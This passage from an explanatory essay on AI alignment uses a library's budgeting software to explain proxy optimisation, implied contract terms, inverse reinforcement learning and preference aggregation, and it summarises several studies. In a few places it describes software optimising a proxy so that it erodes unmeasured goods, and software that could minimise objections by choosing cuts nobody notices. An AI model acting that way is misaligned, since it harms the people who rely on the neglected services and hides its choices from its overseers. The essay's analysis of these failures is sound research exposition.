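Theorem 1 assumes that cutting an unmentioned good always frees resources for the mentioned ones, which is often false. For example, if a library's objective mentions loans but not teaching children to read, cutting the teaching can reduce loans, because children who learn to read borrow books.

Suppose every point of reading help also brings in half a point of loans at no extra cost. Software that maximises loans plus visits will now keep reading help at about 3.3 instead of cutting it to zero. The true total would be highest at about 6.5, so the software keeps the session at roughly half the size it should be, because it keeps only as much as the extra loans justify. Openness, which brings in no loans, still falls to zero.

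The support also has to show up in the data within the period the software measures. A nine-year-old who learns to read on Tuesdays may become a heavy borrower at fifteen, but a budget model that looks one year ahead would miss that. Something that raises the count can also start to lower it. The man by the radiator adds one visit a day to the door counter, so the software slightly favours keeping him, until he starts to shout and three families stay away.

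### Stopping early

Optimising a proxy can do good for a while even if it would eventually do harm. The table follows a library that begins with too few loans and visits, which are measured, and too much reading help and openness, which are not. The software raises loans and visits together while reading help and openness fall together, and the library uses its whole budget throughout.

| Loans and visits (each) | Reading help and openness (each) | Measured total | True total |
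|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Most of the harm comes near the end. Raising each measured good from 5 to 6 lowers the library's overall score by half a point, while the final step adds 0.14 to the measured total but takes away 2 points of reading help and openness. A library that stopped anywhere near the middle would do quite well.

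Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They show that, under their conditions, a very capable system with a fixed objective that scores outcomes causes a catastrophe unless the objective contains an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Their main theorem makes the strong assumption that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another, though they argue that relaxing it somewhat doesn't remove the problem. They also prove that, however little information the designer can convey, there is some proxy that gives a better result than the starting point if it is optimised by the right, limited amount. They call this Goldilocks' Law. Engineers already limit optimisation by ending training early or by keeping a system close to an earlier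 version of itself, but they also give up whatever good the stronger system would have done.

Goldilocks' Law doesn't specify when to stop. The measured total rises in every row of the table, so it can't be used to detect the harm. Neth considers stopping as soon as things get worse, but points out that someone has to be able to tell when that happens. The harm may appear late or have another cause. If the town's children read worse in three years, that might be because the library shrank the Tuesday session or because the school lost its reading teacher.

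### Changing the proxy

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to make the machine take account of the full state of the world and keep every unmentioned attribute unchanged, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. But they accept that it is hard to build such a machine, which would have to avoid disturbing a long list of things that nobody has written down.

The other is to let people revise the proxy at regular intervals. This doesn't help if the machine can do unlimited damage between revisions, so in the worst case the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. The analysis therefore assumes that the machine wastes nothing, and lowers an unmentioned attribute only to raise a mentioned one. If people also choose the right attributes to mention, and the machine moves slowly enough for them to keep up, each revision makes things better.

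Which attributes the proxy should include depends on their *sensitivity*, which is how much true utility changes per unit of resource spent on an attribute. Suppose the library's levels are 8 for loans, 2 for reading help, and 4 each for visits and openness, a total of 18. An extra unit of budget adds four times as much utility when spent on reading help as on loans. Optimising a proxy that includes only those two, with visits and openness held fixed, brings loans and reading help to about 5.8 each and raises the total to 19.7. Two more rounds, each pairing one of these goods with one still at 4, bring all four to 5 and the total to 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that combining the two remedies in this way reaches the best possible state if utility and costs are smooth and suitably curved.

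Neth objects that the method requires people to measure every attribute, and how much each one matters, in every state. If the library could do that, it wouldn't need a proxy. Inferring the missing attributes from what staff do also has limits. Still, a weaker version of the method is usable. The head librarian may not be able to score reading help, but she can see that it has become scarce and tell the software not to change it this year.

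### Paying people for what can be measured

Economists met the same problem with human workers. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. (In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina was caught giving pupils the answers.)

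In their mathematical model, a worker divides effort between tasks, and the employer can measure some tasks better than others. For a teacher whose untested work nobody can measure at all, the best bonus for test scores is a fraction with this on top:

*B*<sub>1</sub> − *B*<sub>2</sub> × (*C*<sub>12</sub> / *C*<sub>22</sub>)

*B*<sub>1</sub> and *B*<sub>2</sub> are the values of a little more effort on the tested and untested work, respectively. *C*<sub>12</sub> is how much harder one kind of work becomes when the teacher does more of the other, and *C*<sub>22</sub> is how quickly the untested work becomes harder as she does more of it. If the two kinds compete for her effort, *C*<sub>12</sub> is positive and the bonus should be smaller, perhaps negative. If doing one makes the other easier, *C*<sub>12</sub> is negative and the bonus should be larger. So the right bonus again depends on whether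 the measured and unmeasured goods support each other.

In an extreme case, it is best to pay no bonus for the part of a job that can be measured. A homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not whether he is careful, and a careless job is worth nothing to her. If she pays any bonus for speed, he will put all his effort into speed. On a fixed fee he will still do a fair amount of work, because people don't mind doing some work, and he will divide his effort between speed and care as she asks.

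Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that employers should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. The library could do this by letting the software plan book purchases while Ruth keeps a separate budget that the software cannot use.

The fixed fee is harder to apply to machines. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) conclude that a self-driving car may need a weaker reward for speed than engineers could give it, because they can't reliably reward cooperation with other drivers. But while a teacher on a flat salary still cares about her pupils, a machine without a bonus has other motives only if its training has given it some.

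### Terms that nobody wrote

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a machine's reward to a contract. Contracts almost never cover everything, because the parties can't foresee every event, writing it all down costs too much, and a court couldn't verify some of it. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but neither side intends the buyer to pay if the peas are rotten.

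Their main example is a robot that earns a reward for moving boxes across a room. After its training, someone puts a vase in its path. The reward doesn't account for vases, so the robot knocks it over. A human mover whose contract doesn't cover vases either will walk around it. She knows her contract has *implied terms*, unwritten obligations that come from courts and custom. If she breaks the vase, she may have to pay for it, lose her job, get a bad name or feel ashamed. Both sides can sign a short contract because they expect society to fill the gaps.

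They conjecture that AI systems will need something similar from outside their rewards. A machine would have to work out which actions the community would condemn in each case, and count that against them when deciding what to do. They don't mean a list of norms, because the right answer changes with the setting. If the boxes hold urgent medical supplies, for example, the mover should perhaps break the vase, unless it is sacred to the patients.

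The first of these tasks has become much easier since 2018. Language models don't need to be taught about vases, but the unwritten customs of one small staff are still harder for them to learn.

The second task runs into the problems described above. Software can correctly predict that Ruth will object and still close the session if it gives her objection too little weight. And if it tries to minimise predicted objections, it might do best by choosing cuts that nobody notices.

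Prediction also can't replace a court's role in settling disputes. When the parties disagree about what a contract implies, a judge decides, and the losing side can appeal. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield leave open whether people will need to build special legal institutions to settle such questions for robots. In the library, the people with authority could settle them, but only if the software brings the questions to them, as a mover who can't tell whether the vase is sacred can stop and ask.

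## What can and cannot be inferred about values from behaviour

The library's staff would not need to list their values if software could infer them from how the staff act. Computer scientists have studied this idea since 2000 as *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, engineers write a reward function and a machine learns by trial and error to choose actions that score highly. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a person's actions and searches for the reward function that best explains them.

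Copying a person's actions would be simpler than inferring their values, but a copy gives little guidance in situations the person never faced. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that economists independently developed very similar mathematics for inferring preferences from behaviour, and use it to predict how people would respond to policies nobody has tried. One group estimated what Danish drivers want from cars to predict the effects of cutting the country's tax on new cars, one of the highest in the world. The largest application Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Engineers inferred travellers' preferences about traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery from 110 million trips, and used them to improve the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

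Many of these methods assume that people usually, but not always, choose what they prefer. If *r*(*c*) is how much a person values option *c*, the probability that they choose it is

*P*(*c*) = *e*<sup>β*r*(*c*)</sup> / (the sum of *e*<sup>β*r*</sup> over all the options)

where β measures how consistently they choose the better option. If Ruth values keeping the Tuesday session at 2 and closing it at 0, and β is 1, she will choose to keep it about 88 per cent of the time. The software works backwards, looking for the values that make her actual record most likely.

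Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that the same formula covers much more than deliberate choices. Someone who switches off a robot has chosen that over letting it run, and shoes lined up by a front door are there because somebody wanted them that way. But the observer often has to guess what the other options were. If a council rule forbids closing any children's service, the fact that Ruth kept the session shows nothing about how much she values it.

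### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Some ambiguity remains even if the person is known to choose well. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that an expert's behaviour determines the reward only up to a "potential", which is roughly a bonus added when the expert enters a situation and subtracted when they leave it. This bonus doesn't change any of the expert's decisions. In principle, observers can overcome this ambiguity by watching a rational person in enough different environments.

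Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a worse ambiguity, which arises because people make mistakes. Imagine a long queue at the library desk. The librarian spends ten minutes with each visitor while the others wait. Any of these explanations fits what she does:

- She wants every visitor to leave with what they came for, and she is good at her job.
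- She wants to serve as many people as possible, and she is slow.
- She has no goal at all, and would work this way whatever her goals were.
- She wants only to perform exactly the actions she performs, and succeeds every time.
- She wants visitors to leave without help, and gets every decision backwards.

Each explanation pairs a reward function with a *planner*, Armstrong and Mindermann's term for whatever turns a person's goals into actions, including their biases. Their first theorem states that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because one such planner produces the behaviour whatever the reward. Watching the desk for longer won't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer can predict every action.

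Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward, and argue that the rule fails here:

1. Any pair that fits the behaviour also generates it, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. The "no goal" and "wants exactly these actions" explanations need only a few lines of code beyond a description of the behaviour, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be.
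3. A sensible explanation needs much more. It has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is.
4. So a preference for simplicity will favour the empty explanations over the sensible one.

Reversing both the goal and the planner also adds almost nothing to the program's length, so we can't use simplicity to tell a librarian who wants to help from one who wants the opposite and always fails to achieve it.

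These results depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the right answer is the shortest program. The third step is also a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence that human biases are intricate. For example, irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for goods, and seem to do so more for chocolate than for wine.

They conclude that anyone who infers goals from behaviour needs *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. People use such assumptions constantly. If we assume that librarians mostly want to help and are mostly competent, we can learn about a librarian's values from how long she spends with each visitor. If she handles a simple renewal in thirty seconds but spends twenty minutes with a frightened man holding an eviction letter, she probably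 cares about each visitor, whereas a librarian who takes ten minutes over everything is probably just slow. Asking a librarian for her reasons would also help, but only if we assume that she knows them and reports them honestly.

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result about people who misperceive outcomes. Suppose a reading session goes well 80 per cent of the time, but the manager notices only half of these successes. If he also misses half the successes of every other service, he will make exactly the same decisions as an accurate manager whose services succeed half as often. Software given only his decisions cannot tell which of the two managers made them. A record of how the sessions went would provide more evidence.

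Experiments can expose some biases. In the same paper's model of confirmation bias, people discount bad news about options they already believe in. If an observer makes a favoured option fail many times in a row, a biased person will keep choosing it when an unbiased person would give it up. A library could hardly make its own reading sessions fail on purpose, but it could watch how staff respond to disappointing results. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether passive observation alone could reveal this bias.

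### Adding up many people's choices

Chatbot developers usually collect comparisons from many people instead of watching one person at work. Each person sees two answers and picks the better one. The developers use everyone's choices to estimate a single score for each answer, then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. The standard model for estimating the scores, Bradley–Terry, is the formula above with two options and β set to 1.

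In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) asked what these scores mean when there is hidden context. In their example, a company asks users of a college-admissions chatbot whether they want to see information about Pell Grants, which help low-income American students pay for college. Most users are well off and would rather see something else, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. That slightly helps the majority and badly harms the students who needed the information. The hidden context is the users' incomes, which affected their answers but weren't in the training data.

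Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference learning ranks options by their *Borda count*, which is the average probability that people prefer an option to the others on the list:

BC(*a*) = (1/*n*) × the sum over all options *b* of *p*(*a*, *b*)

Here *n* is the number of options and *p*(*a*, *b*) is the share of comparisons in which *a* beats *b*. An option counts as tying with itself, so *p*(*a*, *a*) is one half. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can give any score to any option. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that real training has neither, which makes the underlying voting rule harder to identify.

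The library has room for either a larger fiction display or a desk where people get help with job applications. Sixty per cent of visitors slightly prefer the display, and 40 per cent depend on the help.

| | Benefit to each of the 60% | Benefit to each of the 40% | Average benefit | Share who choose it | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction display | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 60% | 0.55 |
| Job-application help | 0 | 10 | 4 | 40% | 0.45 |

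If everyone always picks what they prefer, the display gets more votes, although the help does nearly seven times as much good on average. Collecting more answers of the same kind won't change this, because a visitor who would be lost without the help still has only one vote.

With more than two options, the Borda count can also go against a majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example that can be adapted to three library projects. Suppose 60 per cent of families value a homework club at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Longer opening hours are worth 3 to 90 per cent of families and 1 to the rest, and new carpets are worth 2 to everyone. The club beats longer hours by 60 to 40 and has by far the highest average benefit. But longer hours get the highest Borda count, because they beat the carpets by 90 to 10 and the club beats the carpets by only 60 to 40. The club would have won if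 the carpets had not been on the list.

No other method of counting these answers would always recover the average benefit. Suppose a proposed change is worth 3 to half the residents of one town and −1 to the rest, for an average benefit of 1. In another town it is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, for an average of −1. Both towns split 50–50, so any method that uses only the votes must give the same result for both.

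Average benefit is not obviously the right standard either. It assumes that one person's 10 means the same as another's, and it gives the most influence to whoever has the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues say could be quite dangerous. The two standards often agree. They give the same ranking if hidden context makes people's valuations of each option vary independently and with the same distribution, as long as that distribution isn't too odd. The job-help desk and the display don't meet this condition, because being out of work affects how much someone values the desk far more than how much they value the display.

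The most direct remedy is to record the missing context. *AllotNet* (2026), a model of judgements about who should receive humanitarian aid, learns several sets of weights and uses recorded facts about each case to choose among them. This is meant to avoid averaging many cultures' judgements into a rule that none of them holds. The library could similarly record whether a visitor is looking for work, if visitors are willing to say.

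### What wavering reveals

The library example assumed that visitors always choose the option they prefer. If they sometimes choose the other, how often they do so shows something about how strongly they feel. Under the Bradley–Terry formula with β equal to 1, visitors who slightly prefer the display choose it only 73 per cent of the time, while those who depend on the help choose the help almost every time, so the help wins by 56 to 44. If β is 5, visitors who slightly prefer the display choose it 99 per cent of the time, and the display wins again.

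*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) defines a method's *distortion* as the worst-case ratio of the highest possible average benefit to the average benefit the method achieves. (Choosing the display over the help gives a ratio of 6.7.) When benefits range from 0 to 1 and β is large, the standard method's distortion is at least about β. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about half of β. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) also proves that no algorithm can learn the ranking by average benefit without some information about who gave which answer.

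Asking the same person the same question several times gives some information about how strong their preference is. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) shows that repeated answers are enough to recover the ranking by average benefit, and that the number of repeats needed grows only slowly as the options get closer. But the proof assumes that people's answers vary exactly as the formula predicts, with a known β. A visitor with a mild but firm preference for the display will pick it every time, and the method will overestimate how strong that preference is.

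### Detecting that something is missing

Siththaranjan and colleagues also propose a method, *distributional preference learning*, to test whether hidden context is affecting the answers. It gives each option a range of possible scores, with a probability for each, instead of a single score. Options on which people's judgements conflict should get a wide range. They summarise a whole dataset with *r*<sup>2</sup>, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the options, and attribute the rest to hidden context.

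Researchers tested the method on a public collection of chatbot answers. Some comparisons were about which answer was more helpful and others about which was more harmless, but the model was not told which question applied. In one version of the method, *r*<sup>2</sup> was 0.89 for the helpfulness comparisons, 0.77 for the harmlessness comparisons and only 0.53 for the two combined, so the method did detect the missing information. This was a fairly easy test, because the researchers had used another AI model to relabel half of the data so that a prompt's content would not reveal which question applied.

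The ranges can also make a system more cautious. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, a standard model trained on the combined data gave the harmful answer the higher score 25 per cent of the time. Another version of the new method, which scored each answer by the bottom 1 per cent of its range, did so 13 per cent of the time.

That kind of caution would be a mistake in the library. The job help has a high average benefit but a very wide range, because some visitors benefit greatly and others not at all. Software that fitted a bell curve to the true benefits and scored each option by its bottom 1 per cent would give the help about −7.4 and the display −0.5. Avoiding options on which people differ makes sense when the low scores represent harm, but here they represent people who don't need the service. Much of a public library's work is for a minority of its visitors.

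A wide range also doesn't show why people disagree. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that if people answer anonymously and must choose a side, a 50–50 split could mean that everyone is answering more or less at random, that half firmly hold each view, or that nobody has a preference. Asking some people twice and letting others decline to answer separates these cases.

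The library could try this with its disagreement over the man by the radiator. If two randomly chosen staff members disagree half the time, but each contradicts their own earlier answer only 5 per cent of the time, the disagreement is stable and probably reflects different views of what the library is for. If staff contradict themselves as often as they contradict one another, they may just find the case hard. A model trained on a single round of forced answers would treat both situations alike.

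### Reading values from what people have arranged

Most of these results concern what people choose while someone is watching or asking. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) points out that people's surroundings also provide evidence. By the time a robot arrives in a house, people have been arranging things there for years. If a fragile vase is unbroken in the middle of a busy room, they have probably been walking around it.

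Their algorithm tries to reconstruct the past. It is given a person, Alice, who has been acting in a small simulated world, and a list of features such as the number of broken vases. It then does the following:

1. It starts with a guess about how much Alice likes or dislikes each feature.
2. It works out what she would probably have done over a set number of past steps if the guess were right and she acted nearly rationally.
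3. It calculates how likely those actions were to produce the world as it is now.
4. It adjusts the guess to make the present state more likely, and repeats.

The robot then acts on a weighted sum of Alice's inferred preferences and the task she gave it. For example, if she tells it to go to the purple door and forgets to mention the vase, it goes around the vase.

Shah and colleagues compared this method with ones that penalise the robot for changing things. In a room with a moving toy train, one of the penalty methods made the robot break the train, because a broken train stays in the same place. In an orchard with two apples already in a basket, the new method led the robot to pick more, while the penalty methods left it idle. When the train needed a battery, only the new method inferred from a missing battery and a running train that Alice was willing to use up batteries.

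The method failed when the vase stood somewhere Alice would never have walked. The unbroken vase was then no evidence of whether she wanted it kept intact, so the robot broke it. The robot did better when it didn't know where Alice had started, because it then considered paths on which she would have had to avoid the vase.

Some of an institution's habits can be interpreted in a similar way. If the Tuesday session has survived several rounds of cuts that ended other activities, someone has probably been protecting it. A habit is good evidence of a value when people had to give something up to keep it and had a real chance to drop it.

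The method depends on knowing how the world behaves when nobody intervenes. Apples don't jump into baskets, so a full basket is evidence of effort. But many office practices continue without effort. A library's membership form may still have a space for a fax number because nobody has got round to changing it, and software that treated every practice as deliberate would infer that the library values fax numbers.

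Inferring values from behaviour also requires knowing how long people have had to act. In the orchard, when the algorithm assumed that Alice had had far more time than she did, it inferred that she cared little about apples, since she could have picked many more. Likewise, software that assumed the staff had had thirty years to set up a job-help desk would infer from its absence that they were indifferent to job seekers, although the need arose only last spring, when the town's main employer closed.

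Values that have never been tested don't show in behaviour. A library's staff might refuse to give the police a borrower's reading history, but if the police have never asked, nothing in the library's records or routines will show it. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the air, which people want but did nothing to arrange.

An institution also contains many people with different goals. Some of its arrangements come from bargains, like the one that led the Tennessee Valley Authority to defend fairly prosperous farmers, and others come from neglect. An algorithm that treated the contents of the library's shelves as deliberately chosen would infer that the staff wanted almost nothing in the language that a fifth of the town speaks at home.

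### What a language model already assumes

Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to an observer who starts with only a preference for simplicity, which leaves room for optimism about language models because they start with much more. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give examples of the assumptions people use to read one another, such as that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that moral values matter more than matters of taste. They thought a full list would be prohibitively complex to write by hand, but language models now learn many of these assumptions from human text.

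Researchers can combine this knowledge with inference from behaviour. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) uses a language model to suggest what an agent might want and how it would act in each case, then weighs these suggestions against what the agent does. For the library desk, a model might suggest that the librarian is thorough, slow or short of colleagues. A month of records would help to distinguish these explanations. A thorough librarian takes longer over harder problems, and if staffing were the cause, a second person at the desk would shorten the queue. The model is very unlikely to suggest that she hates visitors and always acts against her own aims.

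The assumptions in human text can rule out absurd goals and fill some of the gaps in people's votes. For example, a model can predict that help finding work matters more to an unemployed visitor than a fiction display matters to someone browsing. This is a reasonable guess, but it comes from the text the model was trained on rather than the visitors' choices, so staff should be able to see and challenge it.

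A model's general knowledge is less useful for inferring the customs of one small staff, and it can mislead. If most writing about librarians describes them as devoted, a model may attribute a library desk's practices to care when they result from bad management. The fewer records the model has of that desk, the more it will rely on the general description.

The assumptions in human text also cannot always settle which patterns of behaviour are values and which are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and other work in which people's accounts of their own values changed with the order of the questions. Training text contains all of these views. Suppose a lender marks down foreign workers and says this reflects experience, while applicants call it prejudice. A model trained on both accounts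 can describe the dispute, but treating the lender's pattern as a value to be served would favour the lender's account.

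## Measuring models against institutions' past judgements

Many institutions keep records of what they accepted, rejected and rewarded. Researchers can use these records to test how well software predicts an institution's judgements, and how much of that success depends on stated criteria. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, using 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements of them from seven fields: mathematics, programming, law and policy, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour.

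The researchers used judgements that people had already made, rather than asking anyone to rate the texts. Examples include editors choosing stories for a news site's homepage, federal agencies responding to comments on proposed regulations, and a machine-learning conference accepting papers. About 16 million of the judgements are individual decisions, reviews or votes, and the rest come from totals, such as the number of votes or likes. The researchers formed 42 prediction tasks from this material, and their main comparisons use the 28 for which they had all the models they needed.

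### Programs, stated criteria and a trained model

For each task, Spangher and colleagues built three predictors:

- One used only checks that a computer program can run, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests.
- One also used criteria stated in ordinary language, such as "every inference warranted, no jumps" for a mathematical answer. A language model scored each text on each criterion, and a second model learned from past judgements how to combine the scores.
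- The full model was a language model trained directly on the texts and the judgements. It could use anything in a text that helped it predict, whether or not anyone had named it.

The articulability gap is the difference in performance between the full model and the predictor with stated criteria. The researchers measured performance by *AUC* (area under the curve), the probability that a predictor gives a higher score to a random text that people chose than to a random text that they didn't. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect predictor gets 1.

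On a Reddit forum where readers vote on stories people write, the stated criteria reached an AUC of 0.665 and the full model 0.792. Guessing would get 0.5, so the stated criteria matched about 57 per cent of the full model's improvement over guessing (0.165 out of 0.292). This is not the share of readers' taste that the criteria capture, because the full model is itself far from perfect.

The comparison would be unfair if the criteria were poor, so Spangher and colleagues used four automated methods to look for good ones. For example, they showed a language model texts with their outcomes and asked what might explain the difference. They also rewrote the criteria until a language model could apply them more consistently. For the stories, increasing the number of criteria from 8 to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and it was levelling off at about 0.668.

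To estimate what the search had missed, they borrowed a method that ecologists use to count unseen species. If the last round of searching still turned up many new criteria, more are probably left to find. The formula is

value still to be found ≤ *G* × *μ* / (1 − *μ*)

where *G* is the improvement from the last round and *μ* is the share of that round's proposals that were new. If the last round added 0.006 and 40 per cent of its proposals were new, for example, at most another 0.004 remains. This assumes that searches usually find the most valuable criteria first. In five tasks the estimate was above 0.05, so better criteria might still close much of the gap there.

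### Cues unrelated to quality

The full model can also do well for the wrong reasons. A story may get more votes because its author posted it early, and newspapers may pick up a press release because a famous company sent it. Such cues make the gap look larger than it is.

Spangher and colleagues tested for spurious cues in several ways. They scrambled the words of a text, since a criterion that still predicts the outcome after scrambling is probably measuring length or vocabulary. They also asked a language model whether each suspect feature concerned the quality of the work or the circumstances in which people saw it. To check the tests themselves, they added a footnote mark to 55 per cent of popular jokes and 15 per cent of unpopular ones, and the tests detected it. To correct for spurious cues, they deleted them from the texts, compared only texts that shared a cue, or subtracted the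 cue's effect from the predictions.

Subtracting 70 cues lowered the full model's AUC on the stories from 0.792 to 0.737. If the stated criteria stay at 0.665, their share rises from 57 to about 70 per cent. For papers submitted to the conference, subtracting 43 cues lowered the AUC from 0.777 to 0.654, slightly below the 0.668 of the stated criteria. The full model stayed ahead of the stated criteria on only three of the 13 tasks on which the researchers tried this.

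The researchers think this correction removes too much, because longer stories may also be better, and subtracting the effect of length would then remove some of the quality. They treat the corrected scores as lower bounds, and their headline shares match the uncorrected scores.

Timing is a bigger problem for the stories. The time and order in which writers posted them predicted the votes with an AUC of 0.829, better than the full model did by reading them. Correcting for timing as well as the other cues cut the gap from 0.097 to 0.037. Comparing stories posted at similar points in a thread cut it by only about 30 per cent, so timing probably explains part of the gap but not all of it.

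### Which judgements are hardest to state

The table shows averages for 19 of the tasks, before subtracting spurious cues.

| Field | Share of the full model's success that stated criteria don't match |
|---|---|
| Peer review of research | 39% |
| Fiction | 39% |
| Humour | 15% |
| Programming | 14% |
| Comments on proposed regulations | 14% |
| Mathematics | 12% |
| Press releases | 11% |

Surprisingly, stated criteria were about 85 per cent as successful as the full model at predicting which jokes were popular, and programs alone were about half as successful as the full model. In mathematics, automated checks of correctness barely predicted which answer the person asking would accept, while criteria about clear and complete argument predicted it better.

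Peer review looks like the best example of an institution with unwritten standards. Predictions based on the stated criteria were 61 per cent as successful as the full model's for which papers the conference accepted, 64 per cent for which papers conferences singled out for special presentation, and 58 per cent for how often papers were cited. Spangher and colleagues suggest that small research communities set the unwritten standards and newcomers learn them by taking part.

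But each of these results has a weakness. The acceptance gap disappears after the correction for spurious cues. For the other two tasks, the search for criteria was unfinished. The citation gap remains after the correction, but the test covered only 478 papers, and citations measure attention rather than institutional decisions.

Neither model captured all there is to learn about acceptance. When the researchers split each paper's reviewers into two random halves, the average recommendation of one half predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.881. Reviewers have an advantage over a model given only the paper, because their recommendations feed into the decision, but the result shows that the decisions are far from random.

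The median gap also varied with the kind of judge. It was 0.022 when experts picked a few winners, 0.044 when a gatekeeper accepted or rejected each text, and 0.047 when a crowd voted. One expert-chosen list of the year's best very short stories showed no gap. One possible reason for the smaller gap with experts is that they may have to defend their choices, which favours criteria they can state. But across tasks, the researchers found no significant relationship between the gap and how accountable the judges were.

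Gaps also tended to be larger when more people took part in each judgement, with a correlation of 0.46. This is weak evidence for Collins's idea of knowledge that a community holds collectively. The largest groups were crowds, so the effect of group size is hard to separate from the effect of crowd voting. In some tasks the number of voters is also nearly the same as the outcome, since a popular story is one with many votes.

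Stated criteria sometimes predict judgements poorly because several institutions have been treated as one. One task was to predict which posts volunteer moderators removed from four Reddit forums for longer writing. With one set of weights for all four forums, the stated criteria reached an AUC of 0.606, against 0.889 for the full model. With separate weights for each forum, the same criteria reached between 0.696 and 0.837. Much of what had looked unstated was disagreement between forums about which stated criteria mattered. Splitting eight other tasks by agency, subject or genre didn't help, so this explanation applies only to some tasks.

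### What the gap could be

Spangher and colleagues say they have not shown that the gap is tacit knowledge. They tested many other explanations and found little support for several of them. For example, the gap was no larger for texts that the full model's underlying language model could have seen in its original training, so memorisation probably doesn't explain the gap.

The criteria could still omit something an expert would have named. The researchers drew on more than 53,000 criteria from sources such as professional guidance and community rules, but no expert in any of the fields wrote criteria for the study.

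Breaking a judgement into criteria may also lose information. Asked directly whether a paper would be highly cited, the scoring model reached an AUC of 0.835. Combining its answers with the criteria scores raised this to 0.868, close to the full model's 0.884. The scoring model could evidently predict better than its separate scores suggested, though it may have memorised some of the papers.

In a test with stories, a language model wrote a 60-word description of each story without seeing the votes, and the researchers trained a predictor on the descriptions and votes. This predictor scored 0.771, compared with 0.802 for one trained on the stories themselves and 0.665 for the stated criteria. So short descriptions in ordinary words kept about three quarters of the full-story predictor's advantage over the stated criteria. The descriptions covered each story's events and style, and the predictor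 learned from the votes what readers liked. For stories, then, much of the difficulty is in saying which features matter and how much, rather than in describing the features.

Novelty is another difficulty. Two people who read texts on which the full model beat the stated criteria noticed clear writing, surprising turns and new ideas. A model that scores one text at a time can't easily tell what is new, because it has nothing to compare the text with. The scoring model marked 99 per cent of jokes as using an easy or overused idea. Giving the criteria-based predictor information on how similar papers had fared closed 46 per cent of the citation gap, but the same method closed only 12 per cent of the gap for stories. Part of experts' knowledge may therefore be familiarity with other work in their field, like that of the physicists who recognised an outdated attack on relativity.

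The full model also learned some short-lived trends. When the researchers trained it only on press releases up to 2021, it did worse on those from the next two years than both the version trained on all years and the stated criteria. The same test on conference papers showed little decline. An institution that relied on such a model would have to keep checking it against new decisions.

### Choosing by stated criteria

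The gap matters most when software chooses using stated criteria. Spangher and colleagues compared the two models' top choices on 16 tasks in which people had chosen between competing texts. The full model matched people's choices more often in 13 of them. When the two models picked different papers as the most cited, the full model was right 4.4 times as often as the other. The ratio was 2.1 for accepted papers and 1.5 for popular stories.

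They also had three language models write responses to the same prompts, added human responses, and ranked them all with each predictor. The full model's top responses ranked at about the 70th percentile by the stated criteria, while the top responses by the stated criteria ranked at only about the 60th percentile by the full model. For one prompt about a necromancer, the top response by the stated criteria was a scene full of dialogue and rising tension, while the full model's top response was a quieter first-person account with no dialogue.

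The researchers conclude that selecting responses by stated criteria loses some of what people like but don't state, whereas selecting by the full model keeps most of what the criteria measure. Library software that maximises loans and visits similarly neglects reading help. But nobody rated these responses, and the researchers didn't train a system to pursue the criteria. The experiment shows that the two models give their highest scores to different responses, which is only indirect evidence about what people would prefer.

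### Finding a rule in a judge's decisions

Researchers can also infer a rule from a person's decisions. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, did this for 21 magistrates who hold bail hearings in Harris County, Texas. A magistrate decides whether a person charged with a crime can go free on a promise to return to court or must first put up money. The researchers had court data on 22,361 cases, including each defendant's age, charges and criminal history.

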